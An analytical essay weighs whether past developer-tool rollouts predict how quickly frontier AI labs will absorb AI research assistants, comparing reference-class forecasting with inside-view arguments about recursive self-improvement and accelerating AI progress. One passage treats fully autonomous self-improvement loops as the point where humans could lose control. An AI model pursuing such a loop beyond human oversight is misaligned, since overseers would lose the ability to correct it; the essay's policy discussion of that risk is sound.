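# Whether past developer-tool rollouts predict how fast AI labs absorb AI research assistants

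## Reference classes and what is being forecast

An AI research assistant is an AI system that does part of the work of building AI, such as writing training code, running experiments or proposing new ones. The most familiar examples are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit and run code over many steps toward a goal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models, so they both make these assistants and have the most to gain from using them. To change a company's shared code, a programmer or agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews and then merges or rejects.

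Companies have been adopting developer tools, the software programmers use to write, review, test, build or store code, for decades. Some authors forecast from that record that AI labs will absorb AI research assistants slowly. Whether the inference is sound depends on which past cases resemble the new one and on what exactly these authors expect to be slow.

### Forecasting from past cases

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) divides what a forecaster knows into two kinds of information. A publisher predicting a novel's sales, for example, knows something about the novel itself (its author, style and plot) and about how novels usually sell. People rely heavily on the first kind, even when it is sparse and unreliable, and neglect the second. A forecast based on the details of the case is now called the inside view, and one based on the record of similar cases is called the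 outside view. Those similar cases are the reference class.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard example, which Kahneman experienced himself. Members of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel wrote down guesses of how long the job would take, ranging from 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert already knew this record when making a first guess but had ignored it. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and the curriculum went largely unused.

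Projects run late partly because small risks compound. A plan stays on schedule only if nothing goes wrong, and each possible mishap looks unlikely. But with ten independent hurdles and a 95 percent chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing all ten is only about 60 percent. People miss this when they think through the steps one at a time, and the safety margin they add afterwards is usually too small because they start from the original estimate. The outside view avoids this problem by using the completion times of similar past projects, which already include delays.

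Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the idea into a method with three steps. The planner chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The class has to be large enough to give meaningful statistics, but its projects must be similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison. The UK Department for Transport adopted the method for cost estimates in 2004. Flyvbjerg's data on 172 completed road projects imply that a planner who will accept only a 20 percent risk of going over budget should add 32 percent to the initial estimate. For rail projects, the addition is 57 percent.

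None of this requires a forecaster to throw away the details. Kahneman and Tversky propose a correction that uses both kinds of information:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between guesses of this type and actual outcomes. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and ρ, estimated from the editor's record, is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800. If the editor's guesses had no relation to sales (ρ = 0), the corrected estimate would be 4,000 whatever the editor guessed. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

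Later evidence for the method is encouraging but not decisive. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, asked trained participants to tick which principles lay behind each forecast. Forecasts that rested on comparison classes had an average error score of 0.17, against 0.49 for participants without the training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). But participants chose their own questions, and they may have used comparison classes mostly on easy questions with a clear record. The randomised part of the study supports a smaller claim, that an hour or less of training, with comparison classes as one topic among several, improved accuracy by 6 to 12 percent depending on the year. As AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out, the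 questions mostly concerned geopolitics over a few years at most, so the results may not carry over to technology. The advice from the tournament was to start from the outside view and then adjust cautiously for the details.

People also use the method's prestige to support weaker arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, complains in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* that people now apply the phrase "outside view" to trend lines, deference to experts and plain distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He considers a comparison with one or two loosely similar cases an analogy, possibly a good one, because a reference class needs more cases and a closer resemblance. By that standard, someone who expects the next tool rollout to be painful because one software migration was is arguing by analogy.

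### One tool, several classes

Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different records. This is the reference class problem. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates it with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, so the two classes suggest opposite answers about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability face some version of the problem, so a forecaster can't avoid it by switching interpretations.

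Claude Code, as Anthropic's own staff use it, belongs to at least three reference classes. The first is internal developer tools, like the code-search and build systems that large software companies write for themselves. This class has a long history, but few of the tools in it could do a programmer's work unaided. The second is AI coding tools, including the assistants that banks, retailers and software firms have bought in the past few years. Compared with the first class, the technology is much closer to Claude Code, but the organisations are much less like Anthropic. The third is tools that their makers use themselves. This class is probably skewed, because companies like to write about the home-made tools their staff love and have little reason to write about the ones their staff ignored.

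The choice of reference class can affect the forecast more than anything else. In an invented example, internal developer tools took 48 months on average to reach most of a company's programmers, and AI coding tools took 18. A lab employee, going only by the details of the case, guesses 12 months for an AI research assistant, and such guesses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with actual outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky's correction turns the same guess into a forecast of 30 months using the first class and 15 using the second.

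Franklin suggests choosing the class by the features that make a difference to the outcome. The number of bathrooms in a house is correlated with its price, so a valuer should compare houses with similar numbers of bathrooms and ignore irrelevant features such as the street number. The ideal class contains every past case that shares all the relevant features, but it may be tiny. Frontier labs have built coding agents and then used them for their own AI research in only a handful of cases, all of them recent, so the forecaster has to use wider classes that share only some of the features. If those classes lead to similar forecasts, the choice between them hardly matters. If the forecasts conflict, Franklin concedes that there is no accepted method for combining them, and people are left arguing about which feature matters more, as they are in much of the dispute over AI research assistants.

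### When a difference counts

A disanalogy is a difference between the new case and the past ones that could change the outcome. Simply counting similarities and differences does not reveal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example in which "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour flock together, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. The article also describes two stricter conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected to the inferred feature, and the new case must not be known to lack anything that was essential to causing that feature in the old one. The first condition is arguably too strict, since a strong statistical link can support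 a forecast before anyone understands the cause.

Past tool rollouts are a good guide to a new one if they resemble it in the features that made them fast or slow. A difference between the tools matters only if it changes the speed of adoption. For example, a coding agent contains a neural network and an older code-review tool does not, but this is irrelevant on its own because programmers didn't put off using the older tool because it lacked one. If earlier tools spread slowly because people had to learn new commands, an agent that takes instructions in plain English removes that cause, and the old record overstates the delay. If they spread slowly because security teams had to approve them, plain English doesn't shorten the delay, and an agent that runs commands by itself might wait even longer for approval.

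So anyone who claims that a new rollout is different should explain what delayed the earlier ones and give some evidence that the new one won't face the same obstacles. Otherwise, anyone can dismiss an unwelcome record by calling their case special. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. For each of the 59 projects rated seven or higher, the researchers searched a database of 6,219 others and found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a ten to the company's first Czech installation of a standard warehouse package that it had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites.

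Each extra point of perceived uniqueness went with about five percentage points more cost overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the belief causes the overruns, because managers who see no precedents learn nothing from them. That is plausible but hard to establish from a correlation, since managers of troubled projects may also be readier to call them unique. The database search has a problem too. A loose enough definition of "similar" will always turn up some precedent, and deciding how loose it should be is the same problem as choosing a reference class. Still, the warning applies with some force to people inside the labs. Kahneman and Tversky observed that knowing a case closely, or being intensely involved in it, makes the record of other cases look less relevant. Lab employees are the people most exposed to this error because they know more than anyone about how their own tools work.

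Flyvbjerg has a sensible rule for such claims about road and rail projects. Planners may add less to their cost estimates than the record implies only if they have evidence that they will estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did. Flyvbjerg also grants that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky accepted such misses because, they argued, a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the rare exception will also predict many exceptions that never happen.

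Taking the outside view can also mean predicting rapid growth. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a conference for IT leaders where a participant whose company had helped invent text messaging called it a project without precedent. Other participants brought up the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine, whose histories would have suggested a slow start followed by rapid growth. However, the right precedents are easier to spot in hindsight.

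### Three things that could be slow

"Slow absorption" can refer to three different quantities, and a disanalogy that changes one of them may leave the others alone.

Uptake can mean the share of staff who use a tool or the share of work they do with it. These can differ widely. If everyone at a lab uses an agent only to rename a variable once a week, uptake is 100% by headcount but close to zero by work. Uptake can reasonably be called slow if, a year after a lab offers an assistant to all its technical staff, fewer than half use it in an ordinary week. A year is a long time here because the labs replace their models within months.

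Output per person means the amount of finished work of a given quality that a researcher or engineer produces in a given time. It depends on absorption in the strict sense, meaning the changes in skills, review and organisation that turn uptake into more or better results. Merged pull requests are the easiest to count but can mislead badly, because one large change can be split into five small ones without anyone achieving more. Output counts as slow to respond if, a year after most staff have taken up the tool, a comparison on work of equal difficulty still shows no clear gain.

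Forecasters can also predict the speed of AI progress, measured by how long a lab takes to reach a given improvement in what its models can do. They have to allow for computing power, because labs keep buying more chips and that alone can speed up progress. The response is slow if, two years after output per person has clearly risen, the lab still gets no faster improvement from the same amount of computing.

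These cut-offs are conventions, and someone could defend stricter ones, but the quantities differ wherever the cut-offs are set. If every engineer at a lab spends 40 percent of the week writing code and uses an agent that doubles the speed of that work, a five-day week's work takes four days, so output rises by 25 percent. If the additional experiments then have to wait for chips, AI progress speeds up by less than that, perhaps by very little.

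Some of these quantities are also much better documented than others. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that products too different to compare by cost can often be compared by the percentage they went over budget. Uptake can be compared in a similar way, because "months until half the staff use it" means the same thing for a code-review system and for a coding agent. Output per person is harder to compare because people have measured it in so many ways. There is hardly any record for the speed of AI progress, since earlier developer tools mostly served other kinds of software and few people asked how they affected AI research. A forecaster who applies a delay from the history of uptake to the pace of research is using data on one quantity to forecast another.

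## The case for judging by past tool rollouts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument for slow absorption. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations need that long to change how they work. Some observers take a similar view of AI research itself. They see AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University.

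### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path of a technology into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy, along with the organisational and legal changes it requires. Uptake measures adoption, while absorption is mostly part of diffusion.

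A company can release a new model to millions of people overnight, but the later stages depend on how quickly people adapt. Users have to change their habits and learn where the tool goes wrong. Organisations rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so each may have to work out for itself how to use the tool on complex tasks. Other changes need many parties to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise are plain.

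Electricity is their main historical example. The economist Paul David found that for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric dynamos were common but did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who switched to electricity saw large gains only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

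Mistakes in the real world also slow progress. The AlphaZero program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through a similar loop of testing and learning because developers couldn't safely test thousands of bad drivers on public roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra splits this limit into two parts: developers have to wait for a system to fail in real use before they can learn from the failures, and people may not want to be test subjects.

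This last limit probably applies only weakly to AI research. A failed training run wastes money and computing time, but it rarely hurts anyone, and the lab can try again without asking the public. The essay's four stages also mostly describe what happens after invention, and AI research is itself invention. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument for slow economic effects would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument applies to a frontier lab only if we treat the lab as a user of AI that must adapt to its tools like any other organisation. The essay covers this only briefly, predicting that automation will gradually take a larger role in AI development, with no single moment at which AI starts improving itself.

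### The software engineering precedent

Narayanan applied the argument to AI research in a Substack note in September 2026. Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its research and development AI was doing, with a headline number of 26 percent (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Some readers saw signs of a coming intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research produce runaway growth in AI capabilities.

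Narayanan answered with the precedent of AI coding tools. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that once AI could write nearly all code, software output would increase enormously, companies would make their own software instead of buying it, and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code at many teams. These teams release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. They are also finding problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. Narayanan says a similar outcome is not guaranteed for AI research but "should be our default expectation" as the share of highly automated work approaches 100 percent.

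In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier explained the modest gains by comparing software work to a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver the result, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for it. Coding agents have compressed the middle layer, but that layer was never most of the work. Earlier studies put coding at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan estimates that the middle layer was about a third of the job. If so, even instant, perfect coding would raise output by only half.

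They don't expect better models to shrink the outer layers much. Engineers need a deep understanding of the code and the business to decide what a program should do or to vouch for it. When AI becomes good enough to make some decision, every competitor can delegate it too, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Fred Brooks made a related argument 40 years ago in *No Silver Bullet*, that better tools remove accidental difficulties, such as clumsy programming languages, but specifying exactly what the software should do is hard in itself.

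The main evidence that human work holds up software delivery comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. In a smaller analysis of mobile apps, people did not use the resulting apps any more than before. Both results roughly fit this explanation. Still, lines of code are a poor measure of work done, since an agent can write 500 lines where 100 would do, and a team that releases on a fixed schedule can put more into each release. The true gap between the gains in coding and delivery may therefore be much smaller than the gap between these figures.

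Much of the essay is about layoffs, and that part is little help in judging speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to want much more software as it gets cheaper, so a company could keep all its engineers and still produce several times as much.

### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

The note also warns against conflating six things: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Narayanan puts "not equal" signs between them, and there is a different reason for each sign.

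Delegating a task doesn't automate it if someone still has to watch the agent and fix its work. In SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions from open-source developers who volunteered their logs, only 44 percent of the code agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. Unreliability is part of the problem. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might succeed every time on 70 percent of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A lab could leave the first agent alone with the tasks it has mastered, but would have to check everything the second one did. In the ICML keynote, Narayanan reports that the accuracy of models from three frontier companies had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

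Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people can specify precisely enough to call a task, leaving people the "interstitial" work in between, such as figuring out what to do next. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says people are unlikely to leave this work to AI because of "unknown unknowns". He therefore predicts that automating 100 percent of tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause any sudden jump. This prediction is hard to prove wrong because anything AI hasn't taken over can count as interstitial. For predicting the pace of research, it is more useful to ask how many hours the interstitial work takes. If a project needs three hours of a researcher's judgement where it used to need 30, people still limit the pace, but much less than before.

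Automating a process may not speed up progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole, by most measures, has advanced more slowly. In AI, the number of papers has doubled in under two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. *AI as Normal Technology* cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan argues that AI could make this worse, because researchers who use the same few models will tend to have the same ideas.

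*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes work by Evans and co-authors in which scientists who used AI wrote more papers, received more citations and won promotion sooner, but AI-enabled research concentrated on a smaller set of topical questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to pick up both AI and fashionable topics. Some of the apparent rise in productivity may also come from how papers are counted. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) finds that output per author has grown since November 2022 mostly because papers have more co-authors.

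It is less clear how far the paradox applies to a frontier lab. Universities reward researchers for publishing papers, whether or not the papers prove useful. A lab wants a better model and can often find out within days or weeks whether an idea helped. It could still suffer if all its teams took their ideas from the same AI, and Narayanan thinks it is too early to know. He also says that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, which makes it hard to be confident about whether progress has slowed.

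Progress could also speed up without recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build better ones. People might still direct every step but work faster. Narayanan complains that companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" very loosely. At one extreme, a model suggests thousands of small changes to a training setup and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI replaces the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas now help improve it.

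Narayanan doubts the last step, from self-improvement to an intelligence explosion, because many limits lie outside the lab. Even excellent cancer drugs designed by an AI system would have to go through clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. That is a good reason to doubt that cures would follow quickly, but it has little bearing on how fast a lab could improve its models.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

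Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI research can be reconstructed in four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI writes nearly all the code in many software teams, but their output has risen only moderately.
2. Output lags because people still have to understand the system, decide what to build and answer for the result, and better models do not remove that work.
3. Frontier labs are in the same position, with people standing between the AI research assistant and the finished research.
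4. Organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new tool, even when they would gain from doing it quickly.
5. Therefore, without specific evidence to the contrary, AI research will speed up moderately and gradually as AI takes over its tasks.

Opponents point to three differences from past rollouts. The first is that frontier labs build the tools they adopt. This counts against premise 3, because a lab can retrain an assistant that keeps failing at some part of research, while a bank has to wait for the vendor. The second is that agents can adapt to a codebase, which counts against premise 2. An agent that can read all the code and its history may supply some of the understanding that engineers now spend time acquiring. The third is the unusually strong pressure to automate AI research, which counts against premise 4. A lab that thinks it is in a race might reorganise in months.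 It might also skip some of the checking, since liability law makes companies careful about what they sell but is much less relevant to code for an internal experiment.

These replies succeed only if the differences between AI research assistants and past developer tools reduce the human time that goes into each result. Showing that labs roll out the assistants quickly is not enough, because the argument already allows for nearly complete uptake.

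Evidence from inside a lab supports premise 3. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But human attention had become the bottleneck, although Anthropic builds the tool itself. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. However, employees have started building tools to monitor the agents, so the bottleneck may ease.

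Premise 1 is true, but it describes only one technology over about a year. By Kokotajlo's standard, that makes it closer to an analogy than a reference class. The longer history of developer tools also supports the argument less than one might expect. In the ICML keynote, Narayanan says that software has gone through many waves of technology since machine code, each of which made programmers nearly ten times as productive. He is explaining why programming jobs multiplied, but anyone who forecasts from past developer tools has to count those waves too, and they suggest gains much larger than 30 percent. Narayanan could fairly answer that today's coding agents resemble AI research assistants more closely than a 1950s compiler does.

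### From slow uptake to slow gains

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the claim that people were adopting AI unusually fast. A popular comparison found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20 percent used personal computers within three years of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the comparison left out hours of use and the high price of a PC, and that by some measures AI might well be spreading more slowly than PCs did. In their guide that September, they noted that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

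By June 2026 they were calling the adoption of AI in software engineering "exceptionally rapid", and Narayanan's September note assumes that many teams have AI write nearly all their code. The claim is now that gains are slow even where adoption is almost complete.

The two could reasonably call this a refinement. The electricity example was always about a technology widely installed long before its benefits appeared. Their 2025 essay already described AI's effect on real software engineering as hard to measure but apparently modest. They also treat software as a special case, with few regulations to slow it down, and think most of the economy has barely begun to change.

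It is a retreat on uptake, though, at least for forecasting uptake in AI labs. Software teams are the closest large group of users to AI researchers, and they handed over most of their coding to AI despite the limits on learning and habit that Narayanan and Kapoor described. Anyone who still predicts slow uptake in the labs needs to explain why researchers would be slower than ordinary programmers.

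The explanation for slow gains has also changed. In the electricity story, they are a delay, and organisations get the full benefit once they have reorganised. The sandwich story implies something closer to a ceiling, because the human layers stay thick however long one waits. A lab that can reorganise in a year or two might soon get past a delay, but a ceiling would remain. Moderate gains so soon after the agents took over the coding are consistent with both explanations.

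### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that an impressive or disappointing new model shouldn't change anyone's mind much, because their forecast never depended on AI progress stalling. They are developing their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform an industry. They consider such capabilities necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. They concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

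The main exception they allow is recursive self-improvement, and it has become more prominent. The 2025 guide says the thesis holds even if AI starts improving itself, but a footnote says the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan includes the exception in his first argument, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. His September note identifies a fully closed loop, in which people have no role, as the point where humans could lose control, and proposes regulating it. He welcomes a statement from OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

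A closed loop would be a very late test of the forecast, because opponents predict that research will speed up a great deal while people are still involved, with each result taking less and less of their time. Narayanan partly agrees in the keynote. He thinks near-term self-improvement might greatly improve models' speed and efficiency, because a computer can check for gains in both. If AI progress means getting better models from the same amount of computing, more efficient training is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

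His note does contain a prediction that people could check sooner: there will be no "phase change" as the share of highly automated research at Anthropic climbs towards 100 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Testing the prediction would also require Anthropic to publish how quickly its models improve for a given amount of computing.

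## The case that AI research assistants are a different kind of thing

Writers who expect the labs to absorb AI research assistants quickly rarely discuss earlier developer tools. They take an inside view, reasoning from what the assistants can do and how the labs work. The main versions of the case come from Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic. Ball mainly predicts uptake, while the Institute writes mostly about output per person, and Cotra and Patel predict the speed of AI progress.

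### Ball's workforce forecast

Ball predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) that within a year or two, each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Nearly all of the growth would come from AI agents working to make themselves smarter.

Ball asks readers to grant four assumptions: that AI research consists of jobs like optimising software, testing training experiments and building interfaces; that much of that work is software engineering; that AI models are reaching quite high levels of human competence; and that lab leaders are serious about automating research and their staff are truthful about how much code AI writes. The second assumption complicates the case for treating AI research assistants as different, because if AI research is largely software engineering, the record of AI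 coding tools is a good precedent for it, and Narayanan reads that record as showing moderate gains.

The forecast also relies on OpenAI's plans, which Ball describes as hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months. But *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026, with "hundreds of thousands" referring to the hardware it would run on. The number of agents is a loose measure in any case, since a lab can start a thousand copies of a model for an hour and then shut them down.

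Ball is more cautious about how much such a workforce would speed up research. He imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 explore new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that a lab's efficiency improvements let the same computing power do about four times as much each year, which Ball writes as 400 percent. If these gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring 4,000 percent. Ball thinks that is unlikely, and that the gains might only double, to 800 percent, or rise by a fifth, to 480 percent. In the worst case, the agents would find the same improvements sooner.

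The 200 explorers could test their ideas far faster, but Ball says that models often can't come up with interesting hypotheses at all. People would also still argue about which projects get the chips, which he expects to be much harder to automate than coding. So his forecast of enormous uptake is compatible with modest gains in the pace of research.

### Which delays the labs could avoid

An ordinary company that wants a new tool has to choose a vendor, agree a contract and get its security team's approval. A lab that builds its own assistant skips the purchase, and its staff can take complaints to the colleagues who train the model. Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones. The argument is that earlier tools spread slowly because users depended on sellers, whereas labs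 that build their own assistants don't. If so, labs would get a usable tool sooner, but people would still need as much time to check its work, and a lab can only fix the faults it knows how to train away.

The claim about adaptation concerns a different delay, the months users spend learning a tool and rearranging their work around it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. Junior staff carry out tasks that others specify, experienced staff receive a goal and choose the method, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. It places Claude at the middle stage. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would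 normally take two or three days. If agents can find their own way around a company's systems like this, users have much less adapting to do.

They still have to judge the results. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work that does not get faster)

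Narayanan's estimate for software work implies a speedup limit of 1.5 times. The Institute suggests that setting the direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work in AI research. If that means 5 percent, the limit is 20 times. The two sides can accept the same law and reach very different forecasts because they disagree about one number, and the Institute gives no measurement of it.

It offers some evidence that AI could take over part of the remaining share. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had gone off course, and had various models suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model, Mythos Preview, above the human's choice 64 percent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.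 These results suggest that Claude is useful for a second opinion but still some way from replacing a researcher's judgement.

A third delay comes from organisations putting off changes that would benefit them. Rivalry is supposed to remove this delay, because a lab that waits may lose its place at the frontier. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that the labs believe they will fall behind companies they consider more reckless if they don't hand research to AI. Ball points out that labs already offer top researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they clearly value extra research labour highly.

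But the competitive pressure is not new. A forum post, *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding*, argues that every serious lab is already trying to automate AI research, so it would be surprising if easy gains remained. If that is right, competition has already removed most of the delays it can, and the rest come from the difficulty of the work.

### A tool that improves during its own rollout

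These three differences would help a lab reach a tool's full benefit sooner. The authors put more weight on a fourth difference, which would increase the benefit itself. The tool improves while people are adopting it, partly through its own work. In an ordinary rollout, the software changes little, and the gains level off once people have learned to use it. In *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), Cotra had already called this the key difference from other productivity tools. AI models could bring bigger and broader gains, which could keep growing with each jump in scale.

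AI models have improved quickly. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take people about four minutes. At the same success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. A company that spent those two years rolling out an AI assistant would have finished with a very different tool from the one it started with. That could make a slow rollout less harmful, because staff needn't perfect a workaround for a fault that the next model won't have. It could also make their training out of date before they finish it.

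Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and AI systems have been contributing to their own development for a while. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that improved the training of the models it runs on. The case that AI research assistants are different therefore depends on how strong the feedback loop is, not just on whether one exists.

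Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps:

1. A more capable model does more research work, or better work, which adds to the lab's research labour.
2. The extra labour increases the total research effort, as long as the lab has enough computing power to run the experiments.
3. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

Progress accelerates only if each improvement shortens the time needed for the next. Suppose an improvement of a certain size takes a lab 12 months. If the resulting model lets the lab make the next equal improvement in nine months, and the one after that in seven, progress is accelerating. If good ideas become harder to find so quickly that each improvement still takes 12 months, AI is contributing to its own development but the pace is steady.

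In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Davidson then reassessed the three steps. He now thinks the step from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. His view of the step from labour to research effort changed only slightly, because a shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thinks whether progress will keep accelerating "could still go either way".

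### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra draws a stronger conclusion from the same estimate. She works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the evidence that Anthropic had METR redact. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she first works out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become for overall progress to double.

A model's capabilities depend on "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. To double that to four while training compute still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If training compute used to contribute only half as much as efficiency, efficiency must improve 2.5 times as fast as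 before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling itself is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, in which labour and experiments matter equally:

pace of efficiency gains = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

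With the same computing power, a pace two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much after several months at that pace, because the easy ideas are also used up sooner than usual. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes in the outside world. Having ten times as many staff would achieve less, because people working in parallel get in each other's way.

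The figure of ten depends heavily on the exponent the formula gives labour. With an exponent of 0.7 rather than 0.5, a threefold pace takes only about five times the labour, and with 0.3 it takes nearly 40 times. Computing power for experiments may also have grown faster than usual, which Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers a likely cause of the acceleration. If Anthropic had three times as much of this computing power as the old trend implied, the labour needed for a threefold pace under Cotra's formula would drop from nine times to three.

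Cotra notes that her estimate agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These reports are weak support. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was four times, and the company thought even this was somewhat too high, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The extrapolation is that if AI has already sped researchers up this much, better AI should speed them up more. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. These authors use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Linch describes the compounding as a twofold speed-up that becomes fourfold, then eightfold.

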